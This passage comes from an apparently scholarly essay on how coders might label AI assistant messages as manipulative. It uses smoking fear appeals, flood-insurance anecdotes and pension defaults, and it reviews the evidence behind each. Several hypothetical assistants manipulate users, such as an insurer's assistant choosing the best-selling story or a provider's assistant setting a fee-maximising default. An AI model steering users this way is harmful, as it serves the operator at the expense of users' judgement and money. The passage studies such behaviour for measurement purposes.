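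Another defence is that people can know a fact without appreciating it. A smoker may be able to list the symptoms of emphysema without ever having imagined being too breathless to put on a shirt. If a description makes the smoker imagine this, it helps them respond to a reason to quit that they already had. That seems right, but it brings back the problem of saying which emotional appeals are sound.

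The remaining option is to call accurate appeals to fear manipulation but deny that the label implies anything bad. A 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues counts images that warn against smoking as manipulation. A manipulation rate based on such a rule would include honest health warnings.

### Whether the fear fits the facts

People who call a fear appeal accurate may mean that its facts are true or that the fear it arouses fits those facts. An appeal can be accurate in the first sense but not the second. Suppose the assistant gives its description of emphysema, without the figure, to someone who smoked for one month at nineteen. Every sentence about the disease is true, but this person has little reason to fear it.

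A false claim can also produce a fear that fits the risk. A heavy smoker who has never worried about smoking might read that nearly every smoker gets emphysema, only half believe it, and end up about as worried as the actual one-in-four risk warrants. LSE's *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?* considers the more charitable view that a manipulative health campaign might undo the effects of earlier tobacco marketing. It contrasts this with a campaign that convinces men that smoking is certain to make them impotent. These men quit smoking but replace one distorted view with another. Coders should therefore record whether the claims are true separately from whether the fear fits the risk.

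To judge fit, coders can start with what fear-appeal researchers look for. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes how likely a message makes the harm seem for its reader, how bad it makes the harm seem, and whether it says the reader can do something effective about it.

To judge whether a message exaggerates a probability, each coder could write down the chance a reader would infer from it before seeing the real figure. If coders write 90 percent for "nearly every smoker" and the real figure is 25 percent, the message overstates the risk more than threefold. The rule has to specify a period and a group of people, because a lifetime risk differs greatly from a risk for this year. Some true statements don't suggest a figure to compare. One label that Evans and colleagues tested began, "Every cigarette you smoke increases your risk", which doesn't indicate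 how large the increase is.

For severity, coders would check whether the message presents the worst course of a disease as the usual one. The assistant's description passes because it refers to "advanced emphysema". Without the word "advanced", a reader might think everyone with emphysema needs oxygen.

The reader's options for responding to the danger are harder to account for. A message that leaves out the benefit of quitting may suggest that it is too late, and one that promises complete recovery overstates the benefit. But fear can be fitting even when nothing can be done, as it may be for a patient with an incurable disease. In that case, the better objection to a graphic description is that it draws attention to something that no longer affects any choice.

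Coders can agree very closely on what a message contains. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' study, two coders reached an average kappa of 0.93 on the categories they recorded, which included all three of these features. But they recorded only whether a message mentioned or stressed a danger, and did not judge whether it was right to do so.

Coders who know all the facts may still disagree about how much fear those facts warrant. No accepted scale converts a one-in-four chance of disabling illness in twenty years into an amount of fear today. Someone who cares mostly about the next few years may reasonably feel less fear than someone who hopes to see grandchildren grow up. It also matters how afraid the user already is, because a text that corrects one smoker's complacency may push an anxious smoker into panic. One workable policy is to label only clear cases, where hardly anyone who knew the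 facts would think the fear suitable, though the resulting rate would miss borderline messages. A cue that covers all fear appeals would avoid these judgements but would include the doctors' message, so the wording of a cue such as Google DeepMind's matters a great deal.

### How well fear appeals work

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. The experiments compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person in the fear group scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The 40 smoking samples had a similar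 average of 0.26.

Results vary widely around these averages. In one 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, the more frightening message did worse than the comparison by 1.57 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and colleagues nevertheless found no general condition under which fear appeals backfire, and no benefit from going beyond moderate fear. In 21 samples, the difference between high and moderate fear was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. An assistant that makes its description as horrible as possible may therefore be no more persuasive than one that makes it moderately frightening.

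In a later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 participants. They left out attitudes, which are easier to change than conduct, and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour, and 0.27 for smoking. Their result is only partly independent of the earlier study's, because they started with its list of experiments and added 15 comparisons.

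There is less evidence on behaviour alone. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2013 meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, small enough to be due to chance. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

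Fear appeals worked better when they said that the recommended action would help. Bigsby and Albarracín report an effect of 0.35 for messages with this information and 0.18 for those without it. Telling people that they could take the action made no clear difference. If fear worked simply by overwhelming people, information about the remedy probably wouldn't matter so much. However, most of these comparisons are between different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

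### Whether fear helps or hinders thinking

The size of a fear appeal's effect shows how well it works, but doesn't determine the appeal's label under the damage rule. To apply that rule, coders need to know whether frightened people think more carefully about the danger or stop thinking about it.

Opponents of fear appeals say that they provoke defensive reactions. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces this worry to work by Janis and Feshbach in 1953. Frightened people may avoid thinking about the topic, turn against whoever raised it, or play down the threat. Under the damage rule, a deliberately frightening description that made a smoker close the app and stop thinking about their lungs could count as manipulation, even though it didn't persuade them.

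Evans and colleagues tested graphic cigarette warnings on 293 smokers who did not intend to quit, supplying them with their own brand for four weeks. Some packs carried text warnings, some added pictures, and some had pictures with longer text. Among the 244 people in the final analysis, those whose packs had pictures felt worse about smoking and said they had looked more closely at the information. Their average scores for close reading were 3.70 and 3.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.32 for text alone.

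This is some evidence against the idea that fear stops people from thinking. But the text-only warnings were on the side of the pack, while the pictures and their text covered about half of the front and back. Smokers may have read the picture warnings more closely because those warnings were harder to miss.

The trial's statistical model also estimated how the pictures might have influenced intentions to quit. The largest path, with an estimated effect of 0.079, ran directly from bad feelings to intentions. Another, at 0.050, ran from bad feelings to a greater sense of risk and then to intentions. The path that included closer reading came to 0.009, about 6 percent of the total. Smokers with pictures may have read more, but the model provides little evidence that reading more made them want to quit. The estimates for all these paths are also uncertain, because the groups did not differ significantly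 in intentions to quit or in how much they smoked.

The trial also did not clearly show that the pictures taught people anything. Smokers who had seen them recalled more of the warnings, but the researchers counted remembered pictures as well as words, so those smokers had more to recall. When asked to name diseases related to tobacco, the groups did about equally well.

In a longer trial, reported in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) spent three months following daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Graphic labels made them think about quitting more and view their cigarettes less favourably, without clearly increasing their concern about their health. The smokers did not quit more often or smoke less. Perhaps the labels prompted deliberation by spoiling the look of the pack. If so, it would be hard to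 say that they helped smokers appreciate the danger.

Testing whether frightened people still distinguish good arguments from bad measures the quality of their thinking more directly than counting their thoughts does. The data that Tannenbaum and colleagues compiled include eight pairs of small samples in which one group received strong arguments and the other weak ones. If fear sharpened people's judgement, it should have helped the strong arguments more. It did so by a wide margin in three pairs, including one where fear's effect was 0.47 with strong arguments and −0.27 with weak ones. In four pairs the gap was under 0.15, and in the last pair, fear helped the weak arguments far more. These mixed results, from samples of 23 to 54 people, do not support a general rule that fear improves or damages deliberation.

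Labeling the assistant's message under the damage rule therefore requires testing strong and weak counter-arguments on people who have read the message and on people who have read a plain version of the same facts. The weak argument could be that a grandfather smoked and lived to ninety, and the strong one that a doctor advised waiting until another treatment ends.

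## Vivid anecdotes

An anecdote describes what happened to one person or family, whereas the description of emphysema covered a whole disease. An anecdote can therefore be true in every detail and still be a poor guide to what will happen to anyone else. Suppose an American homeowner asks an assistant whether to buy flood insurance for a house with a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year. The assistant tells the true story of the Harrises, who had no insurance, lost their home in a single night and are still paying the mortgage on it.

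### Four versions of the advice

Most floods do much less damage. The average claim on US federal flood insurance between 2020 and 2024 was $63,691, but the median was only a little over $20,000, according to the government's disaster agency (FEMA, 2025). A story about a typical flood would be about replacing the floors and kitchen rather than losing the home.

In the bare version, a housing charity runs the assistant and chose the Harrises' story to show what a flood can do to people without insurance. The assistant doesn't mention how likely a flood is. In the figure version, the assistant adds, "The chance at your address is about 1 in 100 a year." The typical version keeps this figure but replaces the Harrises with a family who paid $20,000 for repairs. The sales version has the same wording as the typical version, but an insurance company runs the assistant. The company tried dozens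 of stories and kept the one that sold the most policies, without caring whether it helped anyone understand the risk.

| Version | Loose bypassing rule | Trickery rule, judged by the facts | Hidden-mechanism rule | Indifference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Manipulative | Manipulative if users overestimate the risk or the damage | Depends on what users know about stories | Not manipulative |
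| Figure | Manipulative | Manipulative if users overestimate the damage | Depends on what users know about stories | Not manipulative |
| Typical | Manipulative | Probably not manipulative | Depends on what users know about stories | Not manipulative |
| Sales | Manipulative | Probably not manipulative | Depends on what users know about stories | Manipulative |

One family's flood is almost no evidence about the odds of a flood at another address. If the story makes a user much more likely to buy insurance, it probably does so by stirring emotion and making floods easy to call to mind. Under the loose rule, that is enough for even the typical version to count as manipulation, although most people would call it good advice.

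Under the trickery rule, the label depends on whether users get a mistaken idea of the risk or give it more attention than it deserves. The bare version leaves them to guess both the probability and the damage. The figure version gives the probability but still suggests that floods usually destroy homes. If manipulation is judged by the influencer's own standards, the charity doesn't manipulate anyone as long as it sincerely thinks the story gives the right impression.

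Numbers can also give a misleading impression. An assistant that quotes the average claim makes a flood sound about three times as costly as one that quotes the median. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 becomes $1 - 0.99^{30}$, or about 26 percent, over a thirty-year mortgage, and people tend to see more danger when they hear the longer-term figure. A coder who looked for distortion only in stories would miss these effects.

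### Leaving out the odds

Suppose the charity left the figure out of the bare version because it feared that users would dismiss 1 in 100 as negligible and go without insurance they need. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". The charity is trying to persuade users of something it believes, but it deliberately withholds a true fact that they might count against that conclusion, and they have no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that this disrespects people's autonomy, even when the conclusion is correct.

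Merely putting the story first would not meet Breakey's definition, and neither would leaving out the figure because there was room for only one point. In a long conversation, that reason no longer applies. Breakey also exempts people whom everyone expects to argue for one side, such as salespeople, so an insurer's assistant could withhold the same figure without meeting the definition.

The indifference rule gives nearly the opposite results. The charity kept quiet about the odds because it thought they would obscure the user's real reasons, so it was not indifferent to those reasons, whereas the insurer was. Both sets of results come from versions of the respect account, so a researcher who tells coders only to look for disrespect would leave them to choose between the versions.

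Incentives can affect whether people use numbers. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) asked members of the public to communicate probabilities and academics to communicate research findings. An incentive to persuade made them 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. The words were not anecdotes, but a researcher could run the same comparison on an assistant by giving it a sales target in half the conversations and counting how often it tells a story instead of giving the odds. The researcher could also change the facts, as with the learner whose trip to Lisbon was off. If the user's house were on a hilltop where floods almost never happen, would the assistant still bring up the Harrises?

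### Stories against statistics

Plenty of evidence shows that stories persuade. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes outweigh statistics when a threat is severe or when the issue concerns health or the reader personally. Statistics are more persuasive when less is at stake. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that narratives increase the risk people perceive and their intention to act. In an experiment that Peters (2024) describes for Rutgers University, news stories with photographs of flooded houses made Americans see flooding as more of a threat. Flood-risk maps had no more effect than having no picture.

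A coder can't use any of these findings as evidence of distorted judgement, because people who had underestimated the danger may have ended up closer to the truth. It is also hard to say how much a story should change someone's mind. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) faced this problem in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, when they asked people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of a product was positive. For one product, participants saw a statistic, such as 4 positive reviews out of 13. For another, they read about a single review, such as a diner's account of stale fish and a rude waiter. That is only one review, but stale fish suggests that other customers were unhappy too, and there is no formula for how much this should change the participant's guess.

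In the experiment, statistics moved people's guesses more than stories did at first, but the effect of statistics shrank by about 73 percent in a day, while that of stories shrank by 32 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that participants could not recall the statistic in 73 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for the story.

This matters for the figure version, in which the odds are supposed to keep the story in proportion. Suppose the odds lower an anxious user's estimate of the risk by 10 percentage points and the story raises it by 8, so the estimate is 2 points lower at the end of the conversation. If the two effects fade at the rates in the experiment, a day later they are 2.7 and 5.4 points, and the estimate is nearly 3 points higher than before the user asked. This is only an illustration, since the participants received stories and statistics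 about different products and never had to weigh one against the other. But a coder who sees the odds in a transcript should not assume that they will still offset the story's effect when the user buys the policy.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, measured distortion directly. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively, starting from 50 percent. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either on its own or with a short passage praising or criticising the company. In half the cases they then learned that the recommendation was about a different company, so the right response was to return to 50. On average, their estimates stayed 1.3 points away from 50, in the direction of the recommendation, when they had seen it on its own, and 4.2 points away when it had come with a passage.

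In a follow-up experiment, people knew that the information was irrelevant before they saw it, yet the stories still moved them by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for the bare recommendations. The effect was therefore not simply due to people missing the correction. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the praise and criticism with neutral description, the two formats no longer clearly differed.

These results are the best evidence a coder could use to argue that a story can distort judgement, because everyone can agree on the right answer. They are less useful for judging a particular message about floods. The stories were analysts' opinions of made-up companies, whereas the Harrises' experience is at least somewhat relevant to the homeowner. It is also unclear how a three-point shift around 50 percent would carry over to a risk of 1 percent, where three points would quadruple the estimate.

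### Whether people know that stories sway them

The hidden-mechanism rule depends on whether users know, or could easily find out, how the story influences them. In two of their experiments, Musolff and colleagues put a version of this question to 2,000 participants by asking whether they had used the irrelevant story in their estimates. Most of the effect came from people who said they had. They recognised the story's influence but did not fully correct for it.

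People who said they had not used the story still moved about 1 point in its direction. The gap between stories and bare recommendations in this group was 0.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.096). Many people therefore seem to notice the influence and some perhaps do not, so the coder has to decide whose awareness counts. As with the vacuum cleaner commission, a disclosure ("Stories like this can make floods seem more likely than they are") would remove the label, but these experiments suggest it would remove only part of the effect.

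### One victim or many

Perhaps the best-known claim about anecdotes is the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to help one identified person than to help many people known only as a number. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) found that people cared more about a victim who had already been chosen than about one yet to be chosen, even if they learned nothing personal about the victim. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that teaching people about the effect made them give less to identified victims but no more to victims presented as statistics.

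Later results have been much weaker. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the 2007 study's entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, which Maier and colleagues published in 2024. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3 percent. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley had already found an average correlation of only 0.05 across 41 effects. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those experiments and adjusted for publication bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

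In a related experiment published in 2005, Kogut and Ritov found that naming and picturing sick children increased what people would give when there was one child but not when there were eight. A replication with 1,835 Americans did not find this pattern, but it capped the hypothetical donation at $5, and many participants offered the full amount, which may have hidden some differences.

A coder therefore should not treat a named victim as a sign that a message distorts judgement. The family's name may not affect the homeowner, even if the account of what happened to the family does. Donations would be hard to use as evidence of distortion anyway, because there is no correct amount to give. If someone gives $3 to help one child and $1 to help a thousand, the gifts may be inconsistent, but that does not show which one is mistaken.

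### What a number leaves out

There is a good case for treating some anecdotes as reasons, because they can show people what living through a flood is like, which they can't learn from a probability such as "1 in 100". Siegrist and Gutscher (2008), in *Natural Hazards and Motivation for Mitigation Behavior*, interviewed 201 people in flood-prone areas, some of whom had recently been through a severe flood. The others strongly underestimated how bad such an event feels. Siegrist and Gutscher concluded that people who communicate about risk should help the public imagine the emotional consequences as well as explain the technical ones.

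If that is right, an assistant that gives only the odds may leave the homeowner with a less accurate picture than one that also tells a story. A defender of the loose rule could agree and count such stories as offering reasons. The coder would then need to decide what each story gives the user a reason to do. An account of how frightening it is to hear water coming up the stairs is a reason to move house or install flood barriers. It is a much weaker reason to buy insurance, because a policy pays for repairs but doesn't make the flood less frightening. The Harrises' mortgage is more relevant, since insurance could have spared them that. So is the statistic that FEMA's grants to households after a declared disaster averaged only $2,704 between 2020 and 2024.

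The interviews also don't justify every sad story. The people who knew what a flood was like had been through a severe one, so their experience of flooding may be no more typical than the Harrises'.

### Comparing estimates with the true figure

A researcher can test whether a story distorts the perceived risk by giving some participants the assistant's full answer and others the same answer without the story. Both groups then estimate the chance of a flood at the address in the next year, with a bonus for accuracy. If the story moves estimates away from 1 percent, that is evidence for labelling it manipulative under the trickery rule, but if it moves them closer, it has corrected a mistake. When the answer includes the odds, the researcher should wait at least a day before asking, because participants who have just read "1 in 100" can repeat it.

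The researcher has to decide in advance how to measure an estimate's distance from the truth. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent, and the typical estimate is 0.1 percent without the story and 2.5 percent with it. The error has grown from 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, but it has shrunk as a ratio, from ten times too low to two and a half times too high. The ratio makes more sense for insurance, since a fair price for a policy rises in proportion to the risk. An average can also hide errors in opposite directions, so it would be better to report how many people in each group come within, say, a factor of two of the truth.

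A story, like a frightening health message, can correct complacent people and mislead anxious ones, so the researcher should recruit participants who resemble the assistant's users.

Participants could also estimate the probability of a flood correctly but wrongly believe that every flood destroys a home. A second question, about the cost of a typical flood, would reveal this error. Dread of a flood can't be checked this way, because there is no true figure to compare it with, and the only available standard, whether the fear fits the facts, is disputed.

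The test also fails to detect misplaced attention. Noggle describes a couple, Jack and Jill, deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, to make her too anxious to stand up to him. Jill may judge the chance of losing her job accurately, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. An assistant could do the same by telling a true story about a flood to a homeowner who had asked about cheaper car insurance.

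A story may even sell a policy without changing the homeowner's estimates of risk and damage. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, links statistics to changes in beliefs and attitudes, and narratives to changes in what people intend to do. The researcher should therefore record purchases along with the estimates. If the story increases sales but doesn't change the estimates, it may have made homeowners care about a danger they already understood, or pushed them into a purchase they still thought unwise. Asking buyers whether they think the policy is worth its price would help distinguish these cases.

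The test cannot separate the typical version from the sales version, since their words are the same. To tell them apart, a coder needs the insurer's records of how it chose the story.

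## Defaults and other choice-setting nudges

An assistant can also steer a decision with hardly any words. Suppose a new employee asks it to prepare the form for joining the company pension. The assistant fills in the name and address, enters 8 percent of salary as the contribution and returns the form for signature. The employee can enter any other figure, including zero, but if they leave it unchanged, 8 percent takes effect. The 8 percent is a default, which is one kind of nudge. Nudges steer people's choices by changing how options appear, without removing options or adding significant costs.

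### One form in four versions

In the silent version, the assistant writes only, "Your form is ready to sign." An independent adviser chose 8 percent because it suits most of the staff, and hopes they will keep it. The announced version adds, "I've entered a contribution of 8 percent, which you can change." The explained version also gives the adviser's reason, that 8 percent should provide a comfortable retirement on this employee's salary. The provider version uses the same words as the announced version, but the pension provider runs the assistant. The provider earns a fee on everything people pay in, and it tried several figures and kept the one that earned the most.

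| Coding rule | Silent | Announced | Explained | Provider | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bypassing rule | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Why the employee keeps the figure |
| Trickery account | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative if meant to pass for neutral advice | Whether the influencer means to mislead |
| Hidden-attempt rule | Manipulative if the box is easy to miss | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Whether the employee can easily see that someone chose a figure |
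| Hidden-aim rule | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Whether the employee can easily find out what the figure is for |
| Indifference rule | Manipulative | Probably manipulative | Probably not manipulative | Manipulative | Whether the method is there to show the employee reasons |

The labels under the hidden-aim rule assume that the employee could not get the reason simply by asking.

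The indifference rule counts against the well-meaning adviser because a number already filled in gives people very little reason to save that much. The explained version does better because the assistant gives a reason, although a coder who labelled the box separately might ask why the adviser didn't leave it empty. Researchers who exclude nudging from manipulation, as Google DeepMind does, might not label any of the four cases as manipulation.

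### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on three explanations for the effect of defaults. The first is effort, since keeping a default pension contribution of 8 percent takes no work. The second is that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The third is that the default becomes their reference point, so an employee who starts at 8 percent may see a cut to 5 percent as losing part of a pension, while one who starts at 3 percent may see a rise to 8 percent as losing pay.

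Under the loose bypassing rule, whether a default is coded as manipulative depends on why the employee keeps it. An employee who takes the default as a recommendation can reason about it by asking who made it and whether they know anything about pensions. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice, as one would expect if people treat a default as advice. If the employee keeps the 8 percent because it seems recommended, the default has provided a reason and is not manipulative. If the employee meant to look into it and never did, the same default is manipulative, because inertia is not a reason for saving 8 percent. Someone who decides that a better figure isn't worth an evening's research is a case in between. Like inertia, a reference point isn't a reason, because the employee's options are the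 same wherever the form starts.

A default can serve someone else's interests even when people reason about it. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that nudging can be compatible with reasoning well, but that designers can then rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. The employee in the provider version may sensibly conclude that whoever filled in the form knows more about pensions, and so end up paying higher fees. A coder using the respect account would object to this, while one using the loose bypassing rule would not.

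To look for evidence on the explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each one was involved in 58 sets of results. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to imply a recommendation or set a reference point, but effort made no clear difference, possibly because few of the experiments varied how hard it was to opt out. Outside the laboratory, that effort can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement. The raters also had to infer what participants were thinking from the design of each study, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 for recommendation and 0.58 for effort. A coder judging a single pension form would have to make the same kind of inference with less information.

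Experiments on decision time give more direct evidence. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), defaults that favoured the desired behaviour had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had more time. This suggests that such defaults work partly by replacing deliberation. But it doesn't rule out that people treat the default as a recommendation, since people in a hurry have good reason to rely on advice.

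The same nudge can also work on two people for different reasons. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson gets a water bill that shows how much an average family uses. Some customers may cut back to fit in, but when Wilkinson saw that his household used more than the average, he looked for a leak and stopped it. A coder who gives the bill one label for all customers has to ignore this difference.

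### How much defaults change choices

Jachimowicz and colleagues found, across 58 sets of results covering 73,675 participants, that people chose an option more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The average difference was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect was clearly positive in 46 sets, unclear in ten and clearly negative in two. *The Limits of Defaults* cites a 2001 study by Madrian and Shea in which 86 percent of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50 percent when it was not.

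Researchers disagree about how far publication bias inflates such figures. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of many kinds of nudge and reported an average of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data assuming that journals had favoured positive results, and the average fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.00 to 0.43, so the evidence did not settle whether these nudges work on average.

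Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on the correction's assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost as many nudges backfire as work, yet 91 percent of the published estimates are positive. Either researchers left many negative results unpublished, or most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, and the data are not enough to tell which. Replication Index applies its own method to the positive results alone and estimates their average effect at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

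Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) report no evidence, after a similar adjustment, that behavioural interventions without incentives effectively mitigate climate change. But an average over very different nudges is a poor guide to the pension form. One of the largest effects in the Mertens data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more after it served bigger portions. Madrian and Shea's comparison is much closer to the pension case, although it concerns whether people join, not how much they pay in.

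Most of the labels in the table would stay the same even if the default had no effect, because the provider would still have tried to raise its fees.

### Telling people about the default

If defaults worked only on people who failed to notice them, announcing the 8 percent default would remove most of its influence. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments that tested this by telling only some participants about the default. Among those in which the default had real consequences, only one found that the message weakened its effect. In that experiment, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent. The others found no clear change or, with some messages, a stronger effect.

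Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*. Defaults accounted for 88 percent of the effects. Nudges with a disclosure changed behaviour slightly more than those without one, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Two corrections for publication bias brought the difference to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well. On average, disclosure seems to leave the effect of a default largely intact.

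Disclosure is a problem for the hidden-attempt rule because an assistant that starts announcing its 8 percent default will no longer be labeled manipulative, even though about as many employees will probably keep that figure.

However, the experiments measure the effect of disclosing a default, not of noticing it. Michaelsen describes two studies in which about a third of participants noticed an undisclosed default and almost 60 percent noticed a disclosed one. Suppose a default raises uptake by 30 percentage points among people who overlook it and has no effect on anyone who notices. With those shares, disclosure would cut the overall effect only from 20 points to 12. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 600 people per group, and most of the experiments Bruns and colleagues list had fewer than 400 in total. So defaults could depend heavily on inattention without the experiments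 showing it. Michaelsen does mention some signs that people who are aware of a default behave much like everyone else.

In most of these experiments the researcher set the default, and often benefited from it, for example when participants agreed to answer extra questions unpaid. Participants may have taken the disclosure as a request. In one study the message had its own effect, nominally larger than the default's. The stakes were usually small, and people might object more to a default that cost them 8 percent of their pay.

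A researcher who uses a hidden-influence rule therefore has to decide whether a notice on the screen is enough or whether users must take it in. If users must take it in, about 40 percent of the people in the two studies that Michaelsen describes were still subject to a hidden default after the disclosure. *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics* sets a stricter test, under which a nudge is non-transparent if people cannot work out who is behind it, what they intend or what means they use. The announced version would fail this test because it doesn't reveal the adviser's intention.

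### Whether some default is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges often reply that every form has a default. If the assistant leaves the pension box empty, employees who ignore it may end up with no pension. They argue that because any form will influence people, choosing the influence deliberately cannot be manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. Likewise, having to put some figure in the box does not excuse the provider for picking the one that earned the most. The example does not settle whether the adviser did anything wrong, because the adviser was not using the unavoidable influence against anyone.

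The designer can often also avoid a default by making people choose. The assistant could ask, "What percentage would you like to pay in?" and wait for an answer. Sunstein favours this for organ donation, where officials can ask people when they collect a driving licence. But he adds that some people welcome defaults because they lack the time or expertise to choose, or don't want to. A new employee who doesn't know what a normal contribution is may be one of them.

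Requiring a choice also gives researchers a baseline. In one experiment that *The Limits of Defaults* describes, 82 percent of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 79 percent when they had to choose and 42 percent when the default was not to donate. Compared with the baseline, the default in favour of donating raised agreement by 3 percentage points, and the default against it lowered agreement by 37. A coder who inspected only pre-filled boxes would have missed the default with the larger effect.

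### Wilkinson's and Saghai's conditions

For Wilkinson, a nudge is manipulative only if the nudger is trying to get people to act in a certain way and also uses a manipulative method. In his pension example, the designers of an opt-out scheme may recognise that some people have good reasons not to save, and want those people to opt out. These designers are not trying to control anyone, so their scheme is not manipulative, even if the same technique would be manipulative when used by someone else. An adviser who hopes that people will keep an 8 percent default is closer to manipulating them than one who only wants a sensible starting point.

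A coder can look for this intention in how the assistant responds to a change. If the employee lowers the figure to 3 percent and the assistant enters 8 percent again on next year's form, the 8 percent was probably not meant only as a starting point.

Wilkinson also thinks that manipulation may not be wrong at all when the target agrees to it. He took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have welcomed being enrolled by default. The target's agreement affects whether the nudge is justified, but a coder should still label the nudge manipulative if it meets both conditions.

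Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, is concerned with control, not manipulation itself, but his conditions are easier to check. He reserves the word "nudge" for influences that people can resist with little effort. They must be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from going along with it, and nothing in the situation may seriously undermine either ability. Time pressure, stress, tiredness and deference to authority can all do so. If an influence leaves the options open but is hard to resist, Saghai calls it a "behavioural prod". He judges how easy an influence is to resist by the average person in the group. He counts a default of generic medicines as a nudge as long as patients can ask for the brand without penalty.

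On this test, the same 8 percent default could be a nudge for an employee who reads the form at home and a prod for one who signs it with a stack of other papers in the last ten minutes of a first day. A researcher could therefore give coders the circumstances in which each employee signed, as well as the form.

The test does not cover people who have no view. Resisting means not doing what one doesn't want to do, and an employee who has never thought about contributions has no wish to avoid contributing 8 percent. Saghai says that influences on such people are not nudges, although they may not be strongly controlling either. This is a serious gap when the test is applied to AI assistants, because users often delegate the decisions they have no opinion about.

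### Defaults outside the text

A coder who reads only the sentences would find nothing to label in the silent version. The message "Your form is ready to sign" is true, polite and free of pressure, and all the influence comes from the box. The coder would also miss the influence of the order if the assistant listed three pension funds with the provider's own fund at the top.

An assistant that acts on the user's behalf may not show the user a box at all. Suppose the employee writes, "Please sort out my pension", and the assistant submits the form at 8 percent and replies, "All done." The figure stands until the employee discovers it and has it changed. If that takes a phone call and a two-week wait, the assistant has made the default much harder to change, and it is no longer a nudge. The employee agreed to let the assistant choose, but presumably not to let it choose a figure for the sake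 of the provider's fees.

To catch such cases, researchers have to save the conversation along with each form as the user first saw it, the order of each list, a record of what the assistant did, and the number of steps needed to undo it.

Coders also have to decide what to count. If an assistant fills in 20 boxes on each form and one of those boxes is manipulative, the manipulation rate is 100 percent by form and 5 percent by box. If the coders see only the messages, the rate is zero. Most boxes, such as the one for the employee's name, are filled in to save typing, so a rule could limit the count to settings that an informed user might want to change.

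Once researchers have the forms, they can also remove the provider's fee from the assistant's instructions and see whether the figure in the box changes.

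## What current AI studies count as manipulation

Philosophers usually defend one account of manipulation against the others, but researchers who study AI systems have more often combined several. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model's message as manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the model, and does so because the message bypassed their deliberation, gave them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. Any one of these three causes is enough. Pressure means that the model would make the person worse off in some way for refusing.

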